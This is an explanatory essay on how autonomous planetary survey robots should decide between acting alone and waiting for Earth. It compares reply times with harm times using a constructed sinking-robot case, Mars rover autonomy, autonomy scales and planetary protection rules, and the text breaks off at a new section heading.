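# Autonomous robots beyond the reach of human oversight: how a planetary survey robot should act in situations nobody foresaw

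## Why distance changes the problem

A robot works beyond the reach of human oversight when no person can see what it is doing, decide on a correction and deliver it in time. Rovers on Mars work this way for much of each day, as do probes in the outer solar system and vehicles that travel under ice or along the deep sea floor. Such machines need autonomy, which *Robotics and Autonomy for Space Applications* (Nesnas, 2023) defines, in NASA's words, as a system's ability to achieve goals "while operating independently of external control".

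Nesnas, a roboticist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, points out that the need for autonomy depends on the goal. Commands from Earth arrive soon enough for some goals, but for others the robot would run out of time or energy first. A rover can wait a day for a command to photograph a cliff, but if it starts to slide down the cliff, it has to try to stop without waiting for a command.

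Engineers have decades of practice with routine autonomy, such as keeping an antenna pointed at Earth or steering round a rock, but unforeseen situations are harder. A robot mapping terrain nobody has seen up close will probably meet ground, weather or a combination of faults that its builders never considered, when they cannot help.

### Signal times, contact windows and data rates

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so a better transmitter cannot shorten the delay. NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?* gives the one-way signal time between Earth and the Moon, Mars, Neptune and the Voyager 1 probe. The range for Saturn comes from NASA's *Quick Facts* on Cassini, a spacecraft that orbited the planet from 2004 to 2017. Doubling each figure gives the shortest possible wait for an answer, assuming somebody on Earth replies at once.

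| Place | One-way signal time | Shortest wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| Saturn | 67 to 85 minutes | 2 h 14 min to 2 h 50 min |
| Neptune | 4 h 10 min | 8 h 20 min |
| Voyager 1, November 2026 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

A patient driver on Earth can steer a rover on the Moon by camera, as Soviet crews did with the Lunokhod rovers in the 1970s. Mars is too far away for this. Rover operators plan a route, transmit it and learn only afterwards how the drive went, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never got out.

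At Saturn the delay exceeds an hour. *The longest call* (2016) describes an August 2016 test in which a European Space Agency antenna in Western Australia picked up Cassini's signal after it had travelled 1.44 billion kilometres in 80 minutes. Voyager 1 is much farther out and reached a distance of one light-day on 18 November 2026. Greenwood (2026) reports in *NASA Reveals What Happens When Voyager 1 Reaches Historic Distance* that engineers now need about two days to confirm a single command, and that they generally wait for the confirmation before sending more. Repairs have to proceed at the same pace. Gohd (2026) reports in *Voyager 1 team, unbowed by communications glitch, celebrates epic 1-light-day distance milestone* that the team was dealing with a communication anomaly on the probe when it celebrated the milestone.

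These times are minimums, because a robot can exchange signals with Earth only during a contact window, and the rotation of the planet or moon it is on limits when those windows occur. According to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, the rovers on Mars lose their line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours a day. Perseverance, the newer of NASA's two working rovers, turns its antenna towards Earth to listen for its daily instructions, according to NASA's account of the rover's operations. Saturn's moon Titan turns far more slowly. *Dragonfly* (Lorenz, Turtle and colleagues, 2018) proposed the rotorcraft of that name, which NASA is now building to explore Titan. From the rotorcraft's landing region, Earth is visible for about 192 hours and then hidden for another 192. A lander arriving near Titan's north pole in the mid-2030s, during northern winter, could not communicate directly with Earth at all.

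Communication windows also depend on equipment that other missions want to use. NASA reaches its distant spacecraft through the Deep Space Network, three groups of large antennas in California, Spain and Australia. *NASA expands Deep Space Network with giant new dish in California desert* (Howell, 2026) reports that demand is putting the network under increasing strain. NASA added a 34-metre dish in August (NASA, 2026). Relay satellites can also fail. The Mars orbiter MAVEN relayed an average of almost 900 megabits of data a day, by NASA's figures, until it went silent in December 2025. Other orbiters took over its share, but a robot with only one relay would have lost its link.

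Even when a rover can communicate with Earth, it can send little data. An archived NASA page on the Curiosity rover lists a direct rate to Earth of 500 to 32,000 bits per second, compared with up to 2 million through an orbiter. Each orbiter pass lasts about eight minutes and carries 100 to 250 megabits. Sending 100 megabits directly would take 52 minutes at the fastest rate and more than two days at the slowest.

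Gathering and sending data from Saturn's distance also takes a lot of energy. Lorenz and colleagues estimate from past missions that it takes about 5 millijoules per bit for each astronomical unit (the distance from Earth to the Sun). Saturn is roughly ten of those units away, so a one-megabyte picture takes about 400,000 joules, the full output of Dragonfly's 70-watt generator for about an hour and a half. The ground team (the people on Earth who plan, command and review the robot's work) therefore has to judge from a few old pictures. Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves* explains that spacecraft can already choose which data are worth sending home, so onboard software may have picked those pictures.

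Together, these delays make up the reply time, which is the time from an event until a human decision about it can reach the robot. It consists of the wait for a contact window, the signal's trip to Earth, the ground team's deliberation and the trip back. Whether a reply time is too long depends on the harm time, which is the time from the event until nobody can undo the damage. A rover studying a rock can wait 44 minutes without harm, but 2.6 seconds is too long for a lander that is tipping over.

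Vehicles under ice or in the deep sea can be as isolated as a robot on another planet, even a few kilometres from a ship. Seawater absorbs radio waves, so these vehicles must communicate by sound, which carries far less data, or surface, which ice prevents. *The Challenge of Autonomy* (Straube, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) argues that deep-sea robots need artificial intelligence because communication is very difficult and surprises such as changing currents are likely. Both water and distance would limit communication with a robot in the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. According to Popular Science, Steve Chien of JPL expects that it would have to explore for days, weeks or months without human input.

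### The design envelope and the open world

Every robot has a design envelope, the range of conditions (terrain, light, temperature, slope, faults) that engineers designed and tested it for. The limits of this range are not exact. No laboratory can reproduce Titan, so Dragonfly's engineers match a few parameters in each test and then combine the results in a simulation, as Michael Wright, who leads work on the craft's descent and landing, told the magazine Aerospace America.

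The envelope also covers only situations that somebody thought of. Dragonfly's designers at first worried about cold, since Titan's temperature falls to about minus 180 degrees Celsius. During early design work, they were surprised to find that the craft's own generator could overheat it on a windless day. They then tested thermal software that handles this. Had they missed the problem, Dragonfly could have faced its first windless day without a tested response.

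Roboticists describe the underlying difficulty with the terms closed world and open world, which Robin Murphy explains in the *Long Shot* section of *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2019). In a closed world, designers can list every situation. A factory comes close, because engineers arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. The robot cannot represent anything missing from its list, so if the list leaves out workers and one steps into its workspace, it continues its planned movement and may kill that person. In an open world, nobody can complete the list. Simple reactions still work there. A rule to steer away from obstacles will take a robot round an elephant as well as a chair. Planning is harder because it needs a model of the world, and designers cannot include things they do not know exist.

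In some parts of a planetary mission, engineers can treat the possible situations as known in advance. If Dragonfly has trouble mid-flight and has covered at least half the distance to its chosen landing site, its software will continue there. Otherwise, it can turn back to the take-off point. It will also keep a list of five suitable sites nearby for emergencies. Rules like these are quick to apply and engineers can test them, but they rely on the ground at a surveyed site still matching the survey. Nesnas counts terrain, materials and physical contact among the unknowns that make autonomy necessary, and a rover encounters all three wherever its wheels touch the ground.

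Straube and colleagues describe a field test in which robots explored lava caves on Tenerife as a stand-in for caves on the Moon or Mars. The robots mapped the caves, planned each step and simulated it before taking it. They could not reason about their own condition if a sensor failed or something blocked the way back.

Distance and novelty are each manageable alone, but a survey robot on another world faces both. A remote robot could carry a tested response to every situation only if all of them were known in advance, and a robot in a situation nobody foresaw can stop and ask only if a person is at hand.

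### What live oversight normally supplies

People who supervise a robot in real time do a lot besides steering it, and much of this work is missing from specifications because they do it without being asked.

Human overseers can notice that something is odd. In December 2025, engineers at JPL used the AI model Claude to plan two drives for Perseverance. Anthropic reports that when the engineers reviewed the plans, they had ground-level pictures that the model had not seen. These showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided the route more finely there. The check worked because they made it on Earth before transmitting the plans, but no such reviewer is present during a drive.

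Human operators also interpret instructions. An order to finish a survey does not mean finishing it regardless of the consequences, and in strange circumstances an operator can ask what whoever gave the order wanted. Operators often have to weigh values too, since a robot may have to give up data to save itself, or risk itself to protect the place it is studying. They can also stop the robot, and they can answer for what happened because they were watching and could have stepped in.

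Straube and colleagues also describe a six-week trial in the Utah desert that gives an idea of how much robots have relied on this help. Two rovers completed their mission together, but in particularly difficult situations a person took control of the larger one using an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that turns body movements into commands. Straube and colleagues conclude that most such work still needs people to help robots when they are lost. The trial is roughly a decade old and robot software has improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence of what a robot built today could manage. It is better evidence of when robots need people, which in this trial was during rare, difficult moments rather than routine work.

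When a reply takes hours, designers must build each of these functions in beforehand, leave it to the robot on the spot, or have people perform it late. The robot has to do the noticing itself. People can do much of the weighing of values before launch, while there is time to debate. For interpretation, designers can write down what an order is for, and the robot has to apply that purpose to the conditions it finds. Stopping can be automatic, through a safe mode in which the robot halts its work and waits for instructions, provided that waiting is safe. People remain responsible throughout. They can accept responsibility before launch and answer for the outcome once the records arrive, but they cannot act on it in the hours between.

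### The survey robot case

The survey robot case is a constructed example, with invented numbers and no real mission behind it. A wheeled robot is mapping the surface of a world at Saturn's distance from Earth. It drives onto a salt crust that looks like firm ground, and the crust begins to give way. Under the salt lies liquid brine. Nobody designed or tested the robot for ground that softens beneath it. At the moment when it detects the sinking, the facts are these:

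- The one-way signal time is 80 minutes.
- The next contact window opens in 12 hours and lasts 8 hours.
- The ground team needs 4 hours to reach a decision.
- The brine lies 20 cm below the wheels.
- The robot sinks 2 cm an hour, even when parked, because its waste heat softens the crust.

Waste heat on this scale is realistic. Sunlight at Saturn is about a hundred times weaker than at Earth, so a surface robot there would probably run on the heat of decaying plutonium, as Dragonfly will. Lorenz and colleagues expect Dragonfly's generator to produce about 70 watts of electricity at Titan and some 2 kilowatts of waste heat, which nobody can switch off because the plutonium keeps decaying.

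If the robot keeps sinking at 2 cm an hour, its wheels will reach the brine after 10 hours, which is the harm time. The robot can't send its first report until two hours later, when the window opens at 12 hours on its clock. The report reaches Earth at 13 hours 20 minutes, and the ground team decides by 17 hours 20 minutes. Its command reaches the robot at 18 hours 40 minutes, which is the reply time. The window closes at 20 hours, too soon for a second exchange.

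The robot can stay where it is, reverse along its own tracks, or drive on and finish the survey.

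## Decide which decisions the robot must take alone

Designers must decide in advance whether the sinking robot or the ground team will choose between staying, reversing and driving on. People on Earth know more about the mission and can argue over a hard case, so the robot should normally ask them. It has to decide alone when their answer would come too late to help.

### Comparing reply time with harm time

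If the reply time is longer than the harm time, no human decision can prevent the harm. In the survey robot case, the reply time is 18 h 40 min: 12 h waiting for the window, 1 h 20 min for the signal to reach Earth, 4 h of deliberation and 1 h 20 min for the signal back. The harm time is 10 h, so the wheels would have been in the brine for more than eight hours when a command arrived. The robot therefore has to decide alone, and staying parked is also a decision, because the robot keeps sinking.

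Suppose instead that the contact window had just opened when the crust gave way. The robot would not have to wait for a window and would get a reply in 6 h 40 min, so it should ask. The robot, the crust and the three options are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the type of decision, such as "ask before leaving the planned route", would give the wrong answer in one of them. Whether the robot may act alone should also depend on when the decision arises.

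We can use the same numbers to work out when the robot should ask. Signals and deliberation take 6 h 40 min, so with a harm time of 10 hours the robot can wait at most 3 h 20 min for a window to open. The answer also has to arrive before the window closes, 8 hours after it opens, so if the robot reports more than 1 h 20 min into the window, the ground team has to decide in less than its usual 4 hours. Unless the team can hurry, the robot should ask only if it starts to sink between 3 h 20 min before the window opens and 1 h 20 min after. For the rest of the window it has to decide alone, even though it can still talk to Earth.

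The robot can calculate signal times and windows from the motions of the planets, but it has only the ground team's promise of how long deliberation will take. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma et al., 2026) reports that JPL closed on 8 January 2025 because of the fires around Los Angeles and suspended Perseverance's operations for twelve days. Even in ordinary planning, Curiosity's team often needed more than nine hours to prepare a set of commands. An emergency decision takes less work, but if it took nine hours, the survey robot would wait 11 h 40 min for an answer even with the window open, which is too long.

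The harm time is also an estimate, and in a situation nobody foresaw it may be a poor one. If the robot sank at 4 cm an hour instead of 2, it would reach the brine in 5 hours, before any reply could arrive. A robot that is unsure of its estimate can ask for help, then act alone if no answer has come by the last moment at which it can still act. That deadline has to leave time for the action itself, and the robot's options may get worse with every centimetre it sinks while waiting.

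Designers can sometimes shorten the reply time instead of delegating the decision to the robot. Faster deliberation would not be enough for the survey robot, because it would wait 14 h 40 min for a reply even if the ground team decided instantly. A relay satellite that removed the 12-hour wait would cut the reply time to 6 h 40 min and let the ground team make the decision. Moving people closer to the robot can also shorten the reply time. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes the SUPVIS Justin experiment, in which astronauts on the International Space Station chose tasks for a robot on Earth, and the robot planned and carried out the details itself. A crew orbiting another planet could direct a robot on its surface in the same way.

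Harm can include a lost opportunity. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes two autonomous ocean vehicles that measured chlorophyll as they travelled, changed course to map plankton patches in three dimensions, and used the maps to decide where to sample. A patch may drift or disperse while a vehicle waits for instructions, so the harm time for a sample can be short even though nothing breaks.

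An action that the robot can undo has, in effect, an unlimited harm time, so designers can allow it more freely. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) builds this into the planner of a simulated lunar rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo. The planner must verify that all the conditions for an irreversible action hold before the rover takes it. A reversible action is allowed if no condition is known to fail, but the planner may act on each unverified assumption only once. A rule like this limits what a robot may try once it has to decide alone, which the comparison of times does not determine.

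### What rovers on Mars decide for themselves

Mars is close enough for daily contact, and a rover there usually loses only time if it stops and waits. But the lost time adds up, so missions have let rovers make more and more decisions themselves.

The first decision left to Mars rovers was how to steer around obstacles. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, assessed the ground ahead using 20 measurement points. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, carried the first version of AutoNav, software that lets a rover find its own way between waypoints. The two rovers used it for about 5% of the distance they drove, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). People on Earth planned the rest of the route.

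Perseverance photographs the terrain as it drives, builds a three-dimensional hazard map from 600,000 points and plots a course to the next waypoint. Its path-planning program, ENav, picks a path in two stages and checks it for collisions, with a safety margin for wheel slip. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* attributes a tenfold increase in average daily driving distance to ENav. On 11 October 2026, after five and a half years on Mars, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record of 45.16 kilometres, which Opportunity had taken almost fifteen years to set.

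Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance drove 75% of its distance up to December 2025 in a mode in which it steers around hazards by itself. It drove another 23% in a mode in which it follows a path sent from Earth and ignores its own analysis of the images. JPL states that the rover has driven more than 90% of its distance with AutoNav evaluating the terrain, but that figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground without using the map to steer.

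People also set the limits within which AutoNav works, and these stay in force until people change them, even when they no longer suit the terrain. Engineers mark zones on the map that the rover must keep out of and fix the steepest slope it may climb. When Perseverance landed, the slope limit was 16 degrees, a cautious figure based on the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. That limit worked for nearly all driving on the crater floor. Then the rover reached steeper and rockier ground, and for two months in the spring of 2024 it could not use AutoNav at all. Engineers ran simulations, raised the limit and changed some of the software. The rover started using the new version in August 2025, about sixteen months after they began.

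The second kind of decision is what to measure. AEGIS, a program that Opportunity began using around 2010 and that Curiosity and Perseverance adopted later, finds targets in a camera image, ranks them by criteria that scientists have set, such as size or brightness, and points an instrument at the best one. On the two newer rovers that instrument is a laser. In a 2017 paper in *Science Robotics*, Raymond Francis and colleagues reported that over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS on Curiosity picked the kind of material the scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without it. Perseverance's X-ray instrument PIXL makes a similar choice at a smaller scale. It scans a rock and takes longer measurements at points with an interesting composition. Scientists decide what counts as interesting, and the rover applies their preferences to rocks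 they have not yet seen. A wrong choice usually wastes only some time and energy, so the decision is easy to delegate.

### A rover that sets its own timetable

Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has also decided when to carry out activities. Until then, the ground team set a time for each one. The team could not know exactly how long a measurement would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed extra time and heating. When an activity finished early, the rover sat idle, which wasted energy because just staying awake uses more power than its generator supplies.

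The ground team still chooses the activities, their priorities and the conditions for running them, but the On Board Planner now draws up the timetable on the rover. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) describes how the planner takes the activities in order of priority and finds a place for each. It doesn't move activities it has already placed, which keeps the computation short enough for the rover's processor. It also schedules the heating that motors and instruments need first, and the naps in which the rover recharges. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) lists the events that trigger a new timetable, including waking up, a failed activity, and an activity that ends earlier or later than planned. The planner also revises the timetable every hour while the rover is awake.

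By 25 September 2025 the planner had run for 656 Martian days and produced 10,688 timetables, about 16 a day. No anomaly had forced the team back to fixed schedules. Perseverance was using the planner when it drilled a core from the rock Cheyava Falls, in which scientists have found possible signs of ancient life. In a later talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2026) reports that the planner had run for more than 700 Martian days by December 2025.

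The gain is modest but useful. The ground team can now add optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has time and energy to spare. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96% of these activities went ahead, adding about 7.7% to the planned work. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover ends its days with more charge, so it needs fewer days just for recharging and finishes a long series of scientific tasks sooner. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner had raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%. The two figures are compatible because the 7.7% counts only optional activities. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report a significant fall in idle time. They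 belong to the team behind the planner and are assessing their own work, though the record of more than 10,000 timetables strongly supports their assessment.

The planner's freedom to reschedule can cause a new kind of mistake. The planner uses up the slack that fixed schedules contained, so if a morning activity overruns, it can delay a drive until it is too late in the day to start. The ground team now looks for such cases in advance and sets a time when the earlier activity must stop.

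### Two drives that an AI model planned on Earth

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes the inputs as high-resolution pictures from an orbiter and slope data from elevation models. Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and plotted a continuous path through them with waypoints. According to Anthropic, it built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

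JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. They also compared the route with ground-level pictures and made small changes, including dividing the path between the sand ripples more finely. JPL's statement that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners" applies only to the draft, since people corrected, approved and sent the final plan. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. It still chose its own way past local obstacles, as NASA's animation of the second drive shows.

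How much a mission lets a system decide is separate from how capable the system is. In the drives, a model did work that people usually do, but the rover gained no new freedom. AEGIS is a far simpler program than Claude, yet it has more authority because nobody reviews its choice before the laser fires.

Using AI to plan on Earth can still affect what a robot has to do alone, because it shortens deliberation. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude could halve the time they spend on route planning. If a model also halved the four hours people spend deliberating for the survey robot, the reply time would fall to 16 h 40 min, still much longer than the harm time. With the window open, it would fall to 4 h 40 min, short enough even if the robot were sinking twice as fast.

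The drives have not yet changed normal practice, and in October 2026 JPL still said that planners on Earth choose the waypoints. Matt Wallace, who manages exploration systems at JPL, has suggested putting similar systems on board rovers, helicopters and drones. A plan made on board could not go through the same review, so the robot would have to carry its own simulation or do without the check that the engineers relied on in December 2025.

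### Placing these systems on a scale

Engineers use scales of autonomy to describe how much a spacecraft does on its own. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common standards for Europe's space agencies and industry, set out four levels in its 2008 standard on spacecraft operability. Its definitions suggest where the rovers' systems belong, although the standard does not classify those systems.

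| Level | How the spacecraft carries out its mission | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | The ground controls it directly, and onboard functions deal only with safety | Lunokhod |
| E2 | It follows a plan that the ground made and stored on board | Perseverance's fixed schedules before October 2023 |
| E3 | It adapts its operations to events | AutoNav and AEGIS |
| E4 | It receives goals and plans how to reach them | Remote Agent |

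The On Board Planner falls between E3 and E4. It makes new plans, as an E4 system does, but cannot add activities to the list it receives. Remote Agent, which NASA tested on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, went further by combining planning, execution and fault diagnosis. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that the restricted test demonstrated important capabilities but exposed an execution problem that the ground team had to handle.

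When Dragonfly has trouble in flight, its rule is to continue if it has covered half the distance; otherwise it may turn back. This is a clear case of E3. Aerospace America reported in October 2026 that the craft was in integration and testing, so engineers can still check such rules on the real hardware.

This scale counts only what happens on board, so it has no separate level for the two drives Claude planned. The rover receives the same kind of input whether the route comes from Claude or a human planner.

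The standard grades fault handling separately. At level F1, a spacecraft puts itself into a safe state after a failure and leaves the rest to ground control. At F2, it returns itself to normal operations. The survey robot needs something like F2 for its wheels, because it isn't safe when parked on a melting crust.

A scale like this is useful for writing requirements and comparing designs, but it works less well as a rule for who decides, because it assigns each function one level for the whole mission. The survey robot should behave as if at E2 when the ground team can answer in time, and at E3 or E4 when it cannot. Switching between levels makes the robot harder to test, since engineers have to try each situation under both conditions. The extra work is worthwhile for the few decisions where a mistake could end the mission.

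### What people add, and what waiting for them costs

In *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015), Janet Vertesi, a sociologist at Princeton University, argues for seeing rovers and people as one team. Vertesi observed the scientists and engineers who ran Spirit and Opportunity. They processed the same pictures in different ways to bring out different features, and they moved their bodies like the rover's to work out what it could see and reach. They planned by consensus, so a geologist and a driver who disagreed about a slope had to agree before the team sent commands. On this account, much of what looks like the rover's skill belongs to the team. A mission that leaves a decision to the robot also loses the discussion in which people would have worked out what they were looking at.

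Perseverance's climb out of Jezero Crater supports the argument. In autumn 2024, its planners sent it up a slope that they expected to be easy because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than they had thought, and repeated drives ended in a fault. The planners saw exposed rocks on the northern side, guessed that the wheels would grip better there, and got the rover across by driving it sideways along the slope and backwards. It soon reached ground too featureless for its cameras to track its movement, a problem that probably also brought down the helicopter Ingenuity on its last flight. The planners switched off the usual fault response and required one successful position check every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance, and earlier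 drives had shown that the ground was firm.

These were good decisions about situations outside the rover's normal rules, and people made them using information that the driving software did not have. But people had also misjudged the slope from its appearance, much as the survey robot misjudges the salt crust. Perseverance took about three weeks to climb the slope, which was acceptable because it was not sinking.

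Human oversight is expensive as well as slow. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, more than half of Perseverance's robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the mission could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. A design that depends on a large, experienced team on Earth can fail because of a budget decision made years after launch.

The case for more delegation is strongest where contact is rare and the robot will not last long. *Autonomous surface sampling for the Europa Lander mission concept* (Bowkett, Chien and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible lander on Jupiter's moon Europa. Europa takes 85.2 hours to orbit Jupiter, and the lander could reach Earth directly for only half of that time. Over 90 days it would lose contact about 25 times, for more than 42 hours each time. Radiation and limited power might end the mission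 after several months. If the lander stopped work whenever it needed advice, it could spend up to half the mission waiting. The team therefore built software that handles sampling from start to finish, and demonstrated it with representative hardware on a glacier in Alaska.

Some roboticists would have the robot ask for help only when it is unsure. In a method called KnowNo, the robot lists the next steps that could plausibly be right and asks a person if there is more than one. Researchers calibrate the list on example scenarios, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often it includes the right step. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* points out that the guarantee covers only choices about what to do in situations like the examples, not physical surprises such as softening ground. The method also needs someone who can answer, so a robot on a distant world would still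 have to compare how long a reply would take with how soon harm could occur before it asked.

Designers should let the survey robot decide when to do routine work, but leave the ground team any decision that can wait, such as a route change or a new survey target. To escape from the crust, the robot may move without approval if it estimates that a reply would come too late. When the window opens, it must report what it did. This permission doesn't yet cover what the robot should try to save, or what it may sacrifice to save itself. People have years before launch to deliberate on those questions, instead of four hours.

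## Write down what the robot must protect

The survey robot may move without asking Earth, but it needs instructions about which losses matter most. Designers can write them only after listing everything the robot could damage.

A robot with no people near it can still harm people, because they can suffer a loss without being there when it happens. Somebody who burns the only copy of an archive in an empty building harms everyone who would have read it. A robot on an uninhabited world can also destroy things that matter to people on Earth or to later generations, and it might kill native organisms. The robot does not have to reason about ethics itself, but its designers do, because it will ignore anything they leave out.

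### What a lone robot can harm

The brine under the salt crust might contain native life, which microbes from the robot could harm. Even if the brine is lifeless, the robot could spoil scientific evidence by bringing living organisms or organic material from Earth, which is called forward contamination. The Hebrew article *Towards Crewed Missions* (Blizovsky, 2026) relays the European Space Agency's warning about false positives, in which an instrument detects life that the mission itself brought. Contamination can also hide how far chemistry on a lifeless world had progressed towards life.

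The robot is itself a costly public asset. If it sinks, scientists lose all its future measurements and may wait many years for another mission.

Other states may have equipment or landing sites nearby. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 (United Nations, 2002), equipment still belongs to its owner after it lands on another world. States must act with "due regard" for each other's interests and consult each other before any activity that they have reason to believe could seriously disrupt another state's work. There is no time for consultation when a robot is in trouble, so designers should mark other states' equipment and landing sites as keep-out zones in advance.

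Finally, astronauts may follow the robot. The treaty requires states to immediately report any phenomenon they discover that could endanger astronauts. A salt crust that looks like firm ground could do so, so the survey robot should send the crust's location to Earth before any other data.

### Planetary protection law and policy

Planetary protection is the practice of preventing harmful contamination of other worlds by life from Earth, and of Earth by material from other worlds. Its legal basis is Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, under which states must explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". The US National Academies note that the United States accepted this duty as legally binding when it ratified the treaty. But Article IX does not define harmful contamination or set limits. *Beyond Planetary Protection?* points out that the treaty predates the environmental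 movement and lacks protections found in later agreements.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets out the details in a policy that countries follow voluntarily. COSPAR approved the current version in November 2025 and published it the following January (COSPAR, 2026). The policy's objectives are to keep contamination from compromising research into the origin of life and to protect Earth from material brought back from space. According to COSPAR's website, the policy does not protect celestial bodies "for their own sake" or cover heritage sites.

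COSPAR sorts missions into five categories according to where they go and what they do there.

| Category | Missions | Example destinations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life | Jupiter's moon Io |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest that Earth organisms have only a remote chance of contaminating | Venus, the Moon |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of a body with a significant chance of contamination | Mars, Europa |
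| IV | Landers and probes on such a body | Mars, Europa |
| V | Missions that bring material back to Earth, in addition to their outbound category | Mars, with strict containment |

Rules for Mars landers limit the number of bacterial spores on board. Spores are dormant cells that survive harsh conditions, and engineers count them as a stand-in for all the microbes on a spacecraft. An ordinary lander may carry up to 500,000 spores, including no more than 300,000 on its surfaces, where the average may not exceed 300 per square metre. A lander that enters a "special region" may carry only 30 on its surfaces. Alternatively, its team may clean just the parts that will touch the region to that level and keep them clean until they arrive.

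A special region is a place on Mars where organisms from Earth are likely to replicate, or where native life has a high potential to exist. COSPAR judges whether Earth organisms could replicate by two physical limits, and a place has to exceed both at the same time:

- a temperature of −28 °C;
- a water activity of 0.5.

Water activity measures how much of the water in a material is available to organisms. It is the vapour pressure of water in the material divided by the vapour pressure of pure water at the same temperature, so pure water has a value of 1 and dissolved salt lowers it. Some brines on Earth stay liquid below −40 °C, but their water activity is so low that nothing can live in them, so finding liquid does not prove that a place is habitable. The limits for temperature and water activity are both somewhat below the lowest values at which scientists have reported Earth organisms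 replicating, which leaves a margin of safety.

The main change in the January 2026 policy is that landers on icy worlds, round bodies whose outer layer is mostly water ice, now start in Category IV. A team can move its mission to Category II by showing that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching an environment warmer than −28 °C is below 1 in 10,000. The calculation covers 1,000 years from the start of this century, compared with 50 years from launch for Mars. COSPAR cites an analysis that found material on Jupiter's moon Ganymede would take at least 7,000 years to reach such an environment. It also cites the Dragonfly team's analysis for Titan. It doubts that anyone could make the same case for Europa or for Saturn's moon Enceladus, which may have water close to the surface.

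The rules for Mars are changing too. On 29 September 2026, COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a second way to comply, according to the announcement reproduced in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026). Instead of meeting fixed spore limits, a mission could model how contamination might spread and show that the probability of contamination is at most 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. The proposal still needed approval from COSPAR's governing Bureau, and COSPAR lists the January text as the current version.

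NASA is moving in the same direction. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, reprinted by Cowing (2026), makes 1 in 10,000 per mission the baseline while the agency reviews its rules for every body it explores. Missions searching for life keep their existing requirements. Recommendations are due in December 2026. NASA (2026) also set up a team to reassess the contamination risk for Mars between September and November and publish a report.

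The rules are changing partly because the spore limits do not suit large spacecraft. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, call the current rules insufficient for crewed missions and for robotic craft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface. At 300 spores per square metre, a craft of that size would carry 450,000 spores, 50% over the limit. Protection is fairly cheap for smaller missions. Blizovsky reports a European Space Agency estimate that it makes up at most about 5% of the cost of landing the Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars.

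Isaacman writes that COSPAR originally took the limit of 1 in 10,000 from what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s, although it looks like a judgement about acceptable risk. Designers can use the limit as an agreed standard, but should not treat it as a measure of what an alien ecosystem is worth.

### When the robot finds a habitat nobody mapped

These rules work mainly before launch, when engineers can still clean the spacecraft or choose another landing site. They are much less useful once a robot has landed and finds a possible habitat nobody expected.

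Suppose a team calculates that its lander has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever touching warm brine. The mission meets the limit for Category II, so the team does not have to sterilise the lander. If the ground then gives way under the lander and there is warm brine below, the chance of contact rises to nearly 1. By then, only the lander's cleanliness can protect the brine, and it is too late to sterilise the lander.

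The survey robot may be in this position. The case doesn't give the brine's temperature or water activity, and a mapping robot may have no instrument for measuring water activity. Its own heat complicates the question. On icy worlds, COSPAR disregards brief warming from a landing or crash unless it opens a connection to deeper places naturally warmer than −28 °C. But the survey robot gives off heat all the time and is melting a path to the brine. For Mars, COSPAR recommends judging special regions created by a spacecraft case by case, which requires people and time.

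COSPAR's policy includes an emergency instruction for missions bringing samples back to Earth. If the container may be leaking and nobody can sterilise the sample, the spacecraft must not return. This works because the spacecraft can stay away from Earth. The policy has no equivalent instruction for a lander that is sinking towards a possible habitat and may have no safe place to go.

Designers also cannot rely on the robot to recognise life. In *Science Autonomy using Machine Learning for Astrobiology* (2025), Da Poian, Theiling and colleagues want spacecraft to select promising samples by themselves, but acknowledge that "we do not always know what we are looking for". They leave the final interpretation of any sign of life to people. The survey robot should therefore protect any liquid it has not ruled out as a habitat, whether or not it detects life there.

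### Do alien microbes matter in themselves?

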